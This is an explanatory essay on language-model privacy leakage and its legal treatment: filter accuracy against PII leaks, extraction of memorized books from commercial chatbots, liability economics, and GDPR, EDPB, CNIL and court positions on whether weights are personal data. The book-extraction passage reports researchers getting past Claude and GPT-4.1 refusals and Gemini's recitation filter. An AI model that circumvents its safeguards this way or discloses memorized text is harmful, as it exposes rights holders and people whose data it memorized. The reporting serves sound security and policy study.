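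Some of this increase may come from the wording, because the two prompts differed in more than the instruction to reason. A second experiment varied the number of tokens available for reasoning and covered fewer types of detail. In that experiment, allowing any reasoning raised leakage by 20 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and 6.7 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with about 40 for each in the first.

The details came from the prompt, so these rates don't measure memorization. They are still relevant to chatbots that search the web, which put the text they find into the model's prompt. Ahrend and colleagues also tested how well five filters caught the leaks. The score in the last column combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, with a credit card or Social Security number weighted nine times as heavily as a name or job title.

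| Filter | Share of leaks caught | Score weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 41% | 0.63 |
| Simple trained classifier | 32% | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2, a trained detector | 56% | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 0.74 |

The better judge missed about 15% of the leaks and the weaker one about half. GLiNER2 caught far fewer leaks than Opus but did better on the most sensitive details. If their mistakes were independent, a company that ran both would miss about 7% of the leaks.

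The filters' mistakes are probably not independent, because some models' reasoning was hard for every filter. Opus scored above 0.99 on text from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but 0.256 on text from DeepSeek-R1. The best filter on DeepSeek-R1's text was the set of pattern rules, which scored 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that the model's long reasoning puts personal details in unusual contexts. Newer judges may do better, but a company that changes its main model cannot assume that its old judge will still work.

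A judge's own responses can also leak details. During development, Ahrend and colleagues found that their judge sometimes repeated its instructions and wrote long responses, so they had to restrict it to a fixed format.

### Books extracted from commercial models

Researchers have also tested filters and refusals together on commercial products. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT output memorized text, which the researchers checked for personal data. OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from complying with such requests. This blocked a known way to extract the memorized text but did not remove the text from the model.

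In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to recover thirteen books, most of which they chose because an open model had memorized them heavily. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

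| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers found a way around their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most attempts on other books recovered no more than 10% of the text, although Claude produced nearly all of four books. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

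The safeguards had some effect. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, and Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted early runs. But changing the settings largely overcame Gemini's filter, and GPT-4.1 sometimes complied with a request it had earlier refused. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results in September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four systems, and these results do not show how well the newer models resist the method.

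The experiment shows that refusals and filters did not reliably block text that a model had memorized well. It doesn't show that the models had memorized rare personal details, or that anyone could extract them. Copies and quotations of a famous novel are all over the web, while the piano teacher's number is on one page or eight. The researchers could also check the output against the book, whereas someone looking for the teacher's number has no copy to check against. However, a filter designed to stop long copyrighted passages would not stop a ten-digit number.

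*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives more direct evidence about personal details, but it comes from GPT-J-6B, an older open model that the researchers ran themselves. Given 5,000 nearly empty prompts, the model produced an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in its training data. The researchers had to check each address against the data because models also invent plausible ones. A filter would not need to distinguish real addresses from invented ones. If it caught 96.2% of addresses, the lowest rate for emails in OpenAI's short-example test of Privacy Filter, about 14 of the 374 would get through.

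### Making extraction more expensive

Defenders of filtering can reply that a filter does not have to stop every attempt, because a company that hosts its model has other controls. It can verify who opens an account, limit each account's requests, and log requests to detect suspicious patterns. Someone who downloads the weights of an open model avoids both the filter and these controls.

The book experiments suggest that price alone is a weak deterrent. Gemini's run took 171 requests after the opening one and cost $2.44, or about 1.4 cents per request. At that rate, the 3,000 samples in the phone number example would cost about $43. The actual cost would probably be lower, because a question about a phone number involves much less text than a chapter of a novel. Better refusals increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. For the *Harry Potter* book, the researchers needed 258 attempts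 to get past Claude's refusal and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's, but they still describe this stage as cheap.

Rate limits might matter more than price. An attacker limited to 100 requests a day would need a month to collect 3,000 samples, unless they opened more accounts. The limit would also inconvenience legitimate customers whose software sends thousands of requests. Ahmed and colleagues often sent hundreds of requests in a run without triggering a safeguard, but they did not measure the effect of rate limits or account checks separately.

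Logs can help a company reconstruct what a user was trying to do. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a series of requests from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, including some to edit reports on covert campaigns. A user who seeks one phone number through a few ordinary-looking questions is harder to find. Thousands of similar requests about one person would be easier to notice, but usually only after the chatbot had answered. The logs also contain any personal data that users typed or the model repeated. Ahrend and colleagues include people who gain access to stored conversations among the possible attackers.

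## Relying on legal liability for disclosure

Even a good output filter lets some personal data through, and at present the person whose data the model leaks usually bears the harm. Liability would make the responsible company pay for that harm, and the company could then decide whether to clean its data, train with differential privacy or filter its output.

### The case for regulating outputs

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a paper for the International Center for Law and Economics, a US think tank, Stout (2026) argues that rules written for databases fit language models badly because a model's weights contain no records to look up. Stout argues that the law should instead focus on whether a model's output disclosed something about an identifiable person.

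Liability for disclosure lets a developer release an imperfect model and pay for the leaks that occur. No developer can offer perfect technical protection, because scrubbers miss phone numbers, unlearning is often reversible, and differential privacy makes models much less capable. A rule that no personal data may remain in the weights would therefore be almost impossible to satisfy for a model trained on the web.

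Stout also wants the law to distinguish leaks from inventions. If a chatbot describes John Doe as a lawyer in Chicago, it may only have combined a common name, a common profession and a big city. Stout thinks treating that as the release of a stored record would push developers to suppress useful abilities in order to prevent something that isn't a leak. False statements about real people are closer to defamation.

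The brief is less convincing about how rare leaks are. It gives reproduction rates of about 1% to 4% for recent models on the standard memorization test, but acknowledges that the test mostly uses ordinary text and doesn't measure whether somebody can extract sensitive details. It also cites a rate of 0.1% from the 2021 study of GPT-2, in which researchers confirmed 604 memorized passages among 600,000 outputs. But they checked only the outputs they ranked most promising, so 604 is a minimum. Stout also classifies phone numbers as predictable text, although their digits aren't predictable.

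The argument for a disclosure rule holds even if leaks turn out to be common, because the company then pays more often and has a stronger reason to prevent them.

### What a company that pays for leaks would choose

The economic argument is that the company, unlike the piano teacher, can compare safeguards and change its product. If it has to pay for the harm, it will look for the method that minimizes its total spending on safeguards and compensation to victims, so a legislator doesn't need to know which method that is.

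The following numbers are invented. A chatbot without safeguards discloses private details 1,000 times a year, and each disclosure does €2,000 of harm. A filter stops 60% of the disclosures and scrubbing stops 80%. Their misses are independent, so the two together let through 8% of the disclosures.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Disclosures left | Total if the company pays for all harm | Total if it pays for a tenth |
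|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 1,000 | €2.00 million | €0.20 million |
| Output filter | €0.2 million | 400 | €1.00 million | €0.28 million |
| Scrubbing | €0.5 million | 200 | €0.90 million | €0.54 million |
| Filter and scrubbing | €0.7 million | 80 | €0.86 million | €0.72 million |
| Differential privacy | €5.0 million | 10 | €5.02 million | €5.00 million |

A company that pays for all the harm will combine the filter with scrubbing. It won't use differential privacy, which costs €5 million a year to prevent less than €2 million of harm. But if the data were medical records and each disclosure did more than about €61,000 of harm, the company would switch to differential privacy under the same rule, because it would then be the cheapest option.

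The last column shows what happens if only one victim in ten ever gets compensation. The cheapest choice is then to do nothing. In general, a safeguard saves the company money only if

c < q × h × n

where c is its cost, n is the number of disclosures it prevents, h is the harm from each, and q is the share of the harm that the company pays for. The filter costs €0.2 million and prevents €1.2 million of harm, so the company will install it only if q is above one sixth.

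A court could compensate for disclosures that victims don't notice by multiplying the damages. If one victim in ten succeeds in a claim, an award of €20,000 instead of €2,000 restores the company's incentive to prevent disclosure. A regulator's fine can have the same effect. Either way, someone has to estimate how many disclosures went unnoticed, which is difficult for the same reasons that the victims didn't notice them.

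### Fines, damages and private suits

In the EU, liability for disclosure comes mainly from the GDPR. National regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People who suffer damage from a violation, including distress, can claim compensation. Even if a model passes the EDPB's test for anonymity, a chatbot built on it is handling personal data when it gives a user someone's home address.

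The GDPR regulates much more than disclosure. A company can violate it by collecting data without a legal basis or without telling people, even if no model ever repeats the data. Stout's proposal is much closer to US law, which has no general federal privacy statute. Stout lists five federal laws that cover particular businesses: health-care providers and insurers, credit bureaus, online services for children, financial institutions and video services. A company that trains a general-purpose model on web pages usually falls outside all five.

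Private suits would therefore depend mostly on older privacy torts, such as public disclosure of private facts. This tort would be little use to the piano teacher, who put her number on a public web page herself. The baker's eldest son has a better claim to privacy, but the tort generally requires that a private fact reach the public at large, so an answer to one neighbour may not qualify. The federal health privacy law doesn't cover a developer that copied a village forum. A disclosure-based rule needs a law that makes the disclosure unlawful, and US law may not provide one in these two cases.

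The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To show unfairness, it must prove a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Stout concludes that model weights alone can't meet this standard because any injury depends on a later output. California's privacy law goes further. It requires companies to collect no more data than is reasonably necessary, and it requires some companies to assess risks in advance. But it excludes much publicly available information, so it too may not protect the piano teacher.

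The EU has also rewritten its rules on defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

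Privacy harm is not on that list. The directive's preamble states that privacy infringements "should not by themselves trigger liability", and that destroying data is different from leaking it. People can still bring claims under the GDPR. A leak could also lead to liability under the directive if it caused a harm on the list, such as personal injury, which includes medically recognized psychological harm. If a chatbot gave a stalker a woman's address and the stalker injured her, she might have a claim under the directive, but she would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

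Under the directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This would help claimants in privacy cases find out what was in a training set, but it is available only for product liability claims. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include some open-weight models from public institutions.

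### Italy's fine on OpenAI

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December. Its two main findings, reported in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open about this. The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to check users' ages, report a March 2023 data breach and run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. It ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

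OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome's court of first instance. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one country deals with that country's regulator on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national regulator could act. The Garante, Italy's regulator, formally opened its case in January 2024. On 15 February 2024, the Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's main European office. The judge held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

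The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The judge rejected this distinction, partly because a court would have to examine the merits of each violation before it knew which regulator was competent. The judge accepted OpenAI's objection about competence without ruling on its other nine objections, so the judgment leaves open whether the training was lawful.

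Three years after the breach, the proceedings had produced neither a valid fine nor a decision on the merits. The ruling suggests that a company can move a pending case to another regulator by opening an office there before the first one decides. The rule sensibly prevents several countries from punishing the same conduct in different ways, but it weakens the deterrent if the second regulator must start over years after the breach.

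### Orders to delete a model

An order to delete a model can cost a company more than a fine, because the company loses what it gained from the data. The best-known US example is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged in 2021 that the company had told users it would apply facial recognition only if they opted in, but turned it on by default for most of them. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, but kept them.

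The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos and videos. An FTC commissioner called this an "important course correction", according to the JOLT Digest. The company, later called Paravision, said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

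A more recent case took much longer. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) describes how the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this, and the site didn't tell its users. The FTC opened an investigation in 2019 after a newspaper article and announced a settlement in March 2026. It imposed no fine because it has no power to fine this type of violation. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, confirmed in April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them.

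The settlement imposed no penalties that could have compensated the users, and the deletion came twelve years after the transfer. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them still exist.

Deletion suits these cases because the disputed photos were central to the models. A large language model trains on trillions of tokens, and destroying it over one directory listing would be disproportionate. A court would more likely order the company to unlearn or block the listed number. For an open-weight model, a deletion order would also not affect copies already downloaded.

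None of these cases concerned a language model that repeated memorized text. The Garante's main complaint was about how OpenAI obtained and used its training data. In the 2023 breach, according to PPC Land, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The two US cases were about broken promises over photos. The cases show that regulators can punish misuse of data, but they are poor evidence that liability for a model's disclosures works.

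### Leaks that never reach a court

People seldom learn that a chatbot has disclosed something about them, because the answer goes to someone else. The Israeli developer found out only because strangers began to call him. A stalker who obtains an address has good reason to hide where it came from. The company may have a record of the conversation, but if it searched its logs for disclosures, it would create evidence against itself.

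A victim who does find out has to show where the information came from. As Stout points out, it may have come from the user's prompt, an uploaded document or a web search rather than from training. This is a serious problem for the piano teacher because her number is still on a public page. She could show that the chatbot gives out the number with web search turned off, but only the company can inspect the original conversation and search the training data.

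A law about outputs could avoid this problem by making the company liable for a harmful disclosure whatever its source. That would be simpler and give the company a reason to filter search results too. But Stout wants invented details to fall outside the rule, and the victim often can't distinguish an invented number from a memorized one. The more the law depends on that distinction, the more enforcing it requires examining the weights and the training data.

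Some of the people responsible for a disclosure are hard to sue. With an open-weight model, the person who extracts a number works on their own computer, possibly anonymously and in another country. The original developer is easier to find but did not produce the answer. Stout concentrates on deployed systems, and it is unclear whether a disclosure rule would make the developer pay for what a stranger does with a downloaded copy. A small developer may also have too little money to pay for a large leak, and damages beyond what it can pay give it no further reason to prevent one.

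Compensation can't make a secret private again. This matters less for the piano teacher, who can get a new number and be reasonably compensated by a court for the calls and the inconvenience. The baker's son can't change the fact that he was in a clinic. If his employer finds out, damages may cover his lost wages, but he still has to live in a village where everybody knows, and the court case may spread the story further.

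### Whether liability changes what developers do

Defenders of liability can reply that its main purpose is to prevent harm. A company doesn't need to lose many cases before it acts, as long as it expects a serious leak could be expensive. On this view, a small number of lawsuits may mean the threat is working.

OpenAI's response to the Australian mayor Brian Hood fits this account. When he threatened to sue, the company seems to have chosen a safeguard that cost it very little, which was to block his name. The block inconvenienced everyone else called Brian Hood, but OpenAI did not have to compensate them. Liability leads a company to choose the safeguard that costs it the least, which may not be the best one once the effects on other people are counted.

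Ireland offers better evidence that the threat of fines is credible. Many US technology companies have their European headquarters there, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is their main GDPR regulator. It imposed €4.04 billion in fines between May 2018 and the end of 2025, including €530.77 million in 2025 alone, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). These figures cover every kind of violation, and companies have not necessarily paid the fines.

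The Data Protection Commission also reviews products before launch. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily show the regulator their plans before processing personal data, so that the regulator can identify serious risks while the design is still easy to change. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that the supervision covered about 180 AI products and services. Staff assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and other documents.

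Most of these reviews ended in recommendations. Transparency was an issue in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions, according to Woollacott. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as to avoid helping criminals evade a fraud detector. The commission told companies that explaining their use of data afterwards does not excuse failing to explain it beforehand. The other main subject was whether a company's own interests gave it a legal basis for training on personal data.

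In the *DPC AI Insights Report*, its summary of the findings, the Data Protection Commission claims significant improvements. The commission is assessing its own work, and it offers no comparison with companies that didn't take part, some of which might have made the same changes anyway. Individual cases are more persuasive because the companies had announced or prepared something different. Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* describes a platform that paused its plans to train language models on users' public posts after the commission intervened.

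The strongest example is from 4 December 2026, when the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages. They had intended to collect the messages through AI agents that users connect to their email and messaging accounts. The commission told them that this would violate the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The commission did not name the companies, and it still has to check that they keep this commitment.

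These cases support the claim that the prospect of penalties changes conduct. They don't show that models leak less where penalties are higher, and they only partly support Stout's version of liability. The companies changed their plans because the GDPR restricts training itself. Under a rule that applied only to outputs, the commission could not have alleged a violation, because no model had yet disclosed anyone's messages. Some of those messages came from people who had never used an agent and probably didn't know that a friend had connected one. If a model had later repeated their words to a stranger, they would have been among the least likely to find out and sue.

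## Are a model's weights personal data?

The GDPR applies when a developer collects personal data for training and when a chatbot gives a user someone's home address. Regulators and lawyers disagree about whether it also applies to the model's weights.

Nolte and colleagues argue that if weights are personal data, then storing, uploading, downloading or fine-tuning a model counts as processing personal data. Each would need a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. The piano teacher could ask the developer what the model holds about her, and in some circumstances could have it erased from the weights. A company that downloads an open-weight model would also take on duties towards her. If weights are not personal data, she has these rights only over the training data and the chatbot's answers, and the developer might only have to provide an output filter.

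Under the first answer, the right of access is awkward to apply, because nobody can look up a person in the weights. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a developer could query the model with a standard set of prompts, or ask the person to propose some. The developer would also have to warn that the results are incomplete and that the model may have invented some.

### The Hamburg authority's argument and the replies

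In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. In its view, a model learns only which tokens tend to follow which, and it generates a name and address afresh each time. The authority also doubted that the known extraction attacks were practical enough to matter in law.

It concluded that people cannot demand access to the weights or erasure from them, although they can make such demands about a system's inputs and outputs. It also concluded that a company may use a model lawfully even if the developer broke the law in training it. The Danish authority had reached a similar view in 2023 by comparing models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only aggregate conclusions.

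Nolte and colleagues reply that information can be personal data under the GDPR whatever its format. A JPEG photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even though nobody can see the face in the file's raw bytes. Users can also query a model with someone's name, which they can't do with a statistical report. They add that information about a person does not have to be accurate to be personal data, so a model's errors don't prevent its weights from being personal data.

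They also ran an experiment, editing the weights of GPT-J 6B, an older open model, so that it completed a sentence about the US president's last name with "Macron" instead of "Trump". They take this as evidence that the model stores personal data which developers can change. This evidence is weaker than their legal arguments, since Hamburg could describe the same edit as changing a correlation between tokens. The edit was also incomplete, because the model still answered "Trump" when they worded the question differently.

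The piano teacher's phone number is a better test of the Hamburg argument. If training on her listing makes a model give the real last seven digits a much higher probability than other endings, the weights must contain information about those digits, even if that information is spread across millions of weights. Hamburg describes the mechanism accurately, but it doesn't follow that the model stores nothing about her. The authority's position is much stronger for text that a model has not memorized, and Nolte and colleagues claim only that some models are personal data.

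A more practical objection is that rights of access and erasure would place unmanageable demands on developers. Nolte and colleagues answer that a law can apply even when it is hard to obey. That seems right under the current GDPR, though legislators could reasonably treat the difficulty as a reason to change it.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

National regulators had no common position, so the Irish authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board in September 2024. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted that December, the board told regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR.

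A model is anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely both that somebody extracts training subjects' personal data directly from the model and that somebody obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The regulator must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model, such as someone who obtains leaked weights. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the training data and method, who can get access to the model, what else an attacker might know, the time and money an attack takes, and how the technology is developing.

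Some models cannot pass the board's test for anonymity, whatever safeguards they have. The board's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice and any model designed to use personal data from its training set to answer questions about people.

The board sets no threshold for "insignificant", but the phone number example suggests where it might be. A regulator could hardly call the likelihood of extraction insignificant if an attacker can find the teacher's number in a list of 3,000 samples, for about $43 at the price of the Gemini experiment. If the number is in a single record, differential privacy at an ε of 2 limits an attacker's chance of getting it in one guess to about 7 in 10 million, which is probably insignificant. If the number appears in eight records, the same guarantee rules out very little, and the developer would need other evidence.

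The board also requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average extraction rate is not enough. A model fails the test if it readily gives out one private person's number, even if it reveals nothing about millions of other people. A strict reading would leave few models trained on the open web outside the GDPR, and Nolte and colleagues call the requirement a very high bar.

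Whether a model's weights are personal data can depend on who has access to the model. The EDPB accepts that regulators may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anybody can download. The same weights could therefore be anonymous while a company keeps them internal and become personal data when it publishes them.

### The evidence regulators accept

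The board gives regulators a list of things to examine when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. The list covers every technical layer except later edits to the weights.

| Evidence | What the regulator looks for |
|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Sensible selection criteria; exclusion of unsuitable sites |
| Data preparation | Use of anonymous or pseudonymized data; filters that remove irrelevant personal data |
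| Training method | Differential privacy; techniques that stop a model from fitting single examples too closely |
| Output measures | A lower chance of obtaining personal data through queries |
| Engineering checks | Audits and code reviews confirming that the developer built what it planned |
| Attack tests | Resistance to membership inference, repetition of training text and reconstruction of records |
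| Documentation | The attackers considered, who ran the tests and how, the results and the remaining risks |

No item on the list is decisive. The board warns that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It also notes that output measures may do nothing to stop someone who has the model from extracting training data directly, so a filter alone cannot make the weights anonymous.

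The developer has to prove its claim. The GDPR's accountability rule requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documentation that the safeguards worked, it may conclude that the developer has broken this rule, even if the model contains no personal data.

### Models built on unlawfully processed data

Suppose a developer had no legal basis for collecting the village forum that contains the sentence about the baker's eldest son. A regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the EDPB accepts that a regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The regulator can consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The EDPB then considers three scenarios in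 which someone goes on to use the model.

In the first case, the model still contains personal data and the same developer deploys it. The original violation may make the later use unlawful, depending on the circumstances. If the developer relies on a legitimate interest, the regulator should count the unlawful collection against the developer when weighing that interest against the harm to people. An order to delete the data would prevent the developer from using it later.

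In the second case, another company deploys the model. That company is responsible for its own compliance and should check that the developer did not build the model illegally. It should ask where the data came from, and in particular whether it leaked in a breach or whether a court or regulator has already found a violation. The greater the risk to people, the more thorough the check must be. Filters and access limits that the developer built in count in the deploying company's favour if it cannot bypass them.

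In the third case, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, so the unlawful training does not make that operation unlawful. Regulators can still act against the training. The GDPR also covers any personal data that users type into the system, but the company's handling of that data is not unlawful merely because the training was.

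The third scenario gives a developer a strong reason to invest in differential privacy or reliable unlearning. Critics could object that it also lets a company keep what it gained from unlawful data, because the model keeps its general abilities after the personal details are removed. The best reply is that data protection law exists to protect people, and a model poses little risk to them if nobody can obtain information about them from it. The harder problem is proving that extraction is unlikely. In the PrivUn experiments, a little fine-tuning reversed the effects of common unlearning methods, so a developer who relies on those methods would struggle to prove this.

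The Hamburg authority would have treated every language model the way the board treats a model whose developer has proved it anonymous. Both authorities agree that unlawful training does not necessarily make later use unlawful if the model contains no personal data, but they disagree about how often models contain none. National law may be stricter than either authority's position. The board mentions an Italian rule that bars anyone from using data processed in violation of data protection law.

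### The French method for deciding a model's status

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turned the board's test into a procedure. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), published on 5 January, asks the provider of any model trained on personal data to analyse the model's status and document the analysis.

The provider first looks for signs that the model has memorized personal data. These include names and exact addresses in the training set, rare or duplicated records, a large number of weights relative to the amount of data, and training without differential privacy. Fine-tuning on personal data and a published attack on a similar model are also signs. One sign may be enough to require attack tests, but the absence of all of them does not prove that the model has not memorized personal data. The CNIL gives the example of an organization that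 trains a language model on unmodified web datasets, and concludes that tests are necessary.

The provider should then attack the model, starting with the easiest methods. The CNIL and its partners are developing an audit tool, PANAME, for such tests. Once an attack succeeds, the provider can stop and assume that every type of personal data in the training set is equally easy to extract, or keep testing to find out which types are harder to extract. The CNIL describes a hospital that trains a model on public text and fine-tunes it on pseudonymized medical reports. Simple queries extract some of the public text. The hospital must then treat the medical reports as equally exposed unless it keeps testing. It may need fewer safeguards for the reports if harder attacks fail to recover them.

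### Whether safeguards can take a system outside the GDPR

The CNIL, the French data protection authority, accepts that a company can build a model that fails the anonymity test into a system with safeguards that make the likelihood of identifying anyone insignificant. The use of that system may then fall outside the GDPR, even though the model inside it is not anonymous.

The conditions require that no user, even a malicious one, can access the model directly or recover it by means reasonably likely to be used. The company can restrict who uses the system, alter the model's outputs, encrypt the model and log access to it. Contracts that forbid misuse can supplement these measures but not replace them. The CNIL requires attack tests on the system in every case, but on a model alone only in most cases. It also recommends that the provider publish or share enough documentation for its customers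 to check the claim.

This exemption does not cover the weights themselves. A developer who gives a non-anonymous model to another company still has obligations under the GDPR, even if the recipient plans to put it inside a protected system. The exemption also cannot apply to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because they hold the model directly. It is less clear whether the exemption applies to the company that runs the system. Its customers may be unable to access the weights, but its engineers can, and the EDPB counts the means available to the company as well as to outsiders.

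Narrow systems have the best chance of meeting the "insignificant for any data subject" standard. If a hospital uses a language model to sort letters and the software can return only one of five department codes, no prompt will make it print a phone number, though membership inference might still be possible. A public chatbot that answers open questions from millions of people would have much more difficulty, because refusals and filters do not reliably stop extraction.

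A status analysis can also become wrong without any change to the model, because researchers may invent a better attack. The CNIL therefore tells providers to repeat the analysis regularly. If someone extracts personal data, this may be a data breach, and the provider must notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk. The provider is not necessarily at fault if its original analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the attack. But the CNIL may still require it to retrain or withdraw the model, depending on how serious the incident is.

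### Identifiable to whom?

The EU Court of Justice addressed a related question in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each person's name. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

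The court held that pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But the court judged the duty to inform those people from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, and the SRB knew who had written them. Whether Deloitte could identify anyone therefore did not affect that duty.

For language models, the ruling supports the idea that the same weights can be personal data for one holder but not for another. A business that can only query a well-protected model is in a different position from a researcher who holds the weights and knows how to attack them. The ruling helps the developer less, because the developer had the names in its training data and cannot avoid its duty to inform people by arguing that its customers can't see those names.

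The comparison with coded comments is also imperfect. Deloitte lacked a separate list of names, whereas a model that has memorized the piano teacher's listing can output her name and number together, so the obstacle to identifying her is the effort of extracting them. The sentence about the baker's son is closer to the case the court decided, because it contains no name and a developer in another country could not work out who he is. But his neighbours could, and the same court has held in earlier rulings that data can become personal when a company makes it available to people who can identify someone from it, as happens with a public chatbot.

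### California's answer and an analogy from copyright

Under California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that can output personal information. This is close to what Nolte and colleagues argue about European law. The California law contradicts any claim that information stops being personal when training turns it into weights.

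The law protects the piano teacher less than this suggests. Besides excluding publicly available information, California's privacy act limits the right to deletion to information that a business collected from the person making the request. A developer who copied her listing from a directory did not collect it from her. AB 1008 matters more to someone whose conversations with a chatbot became training data.

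Two courts disagreed on a similar question about copyright within a week in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich held that a model's weights contained copies of song lyrics it had memorized, which simple prompts could extract. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store the photographs it had trained on. The facts may explain part of the disagreement, since the Munich court had near-verbatim lyrics as evidence. Copyright protects the wording of a text, while data protection covers the information in it, so a paraphrase of the sentence about the baker's son might not infringe copyright but would still be personal data.

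### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under its wording, information would not have been personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could. Many companies that deploy other developers' models could have argued on this basis that the weights were not personal data for them.

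The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the change when it agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymization. The EDPB and the EDPS had opposed the new definition in a joint opinion, and the head of the EDPS said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarizes a paper by Korff, an emeritus law professor, who welcomes the withdrawal of the definition but warns that attempts to revive it continue.

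A new Article 88bis in the Council's text could matter more to developers. It would let companies process personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Because it covers operation too, it would apply to weights that contain personal data. Developers would then have less need to prove that their models are anonymous, since they would have a clearer legal basis for using models that are not. Access rights would remain, but the piano teacher would find it harder to argue that the developer holds her number unlawfully and must therefore erase it. She would probably have to rely on her right to object, which the Council's text preserves, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

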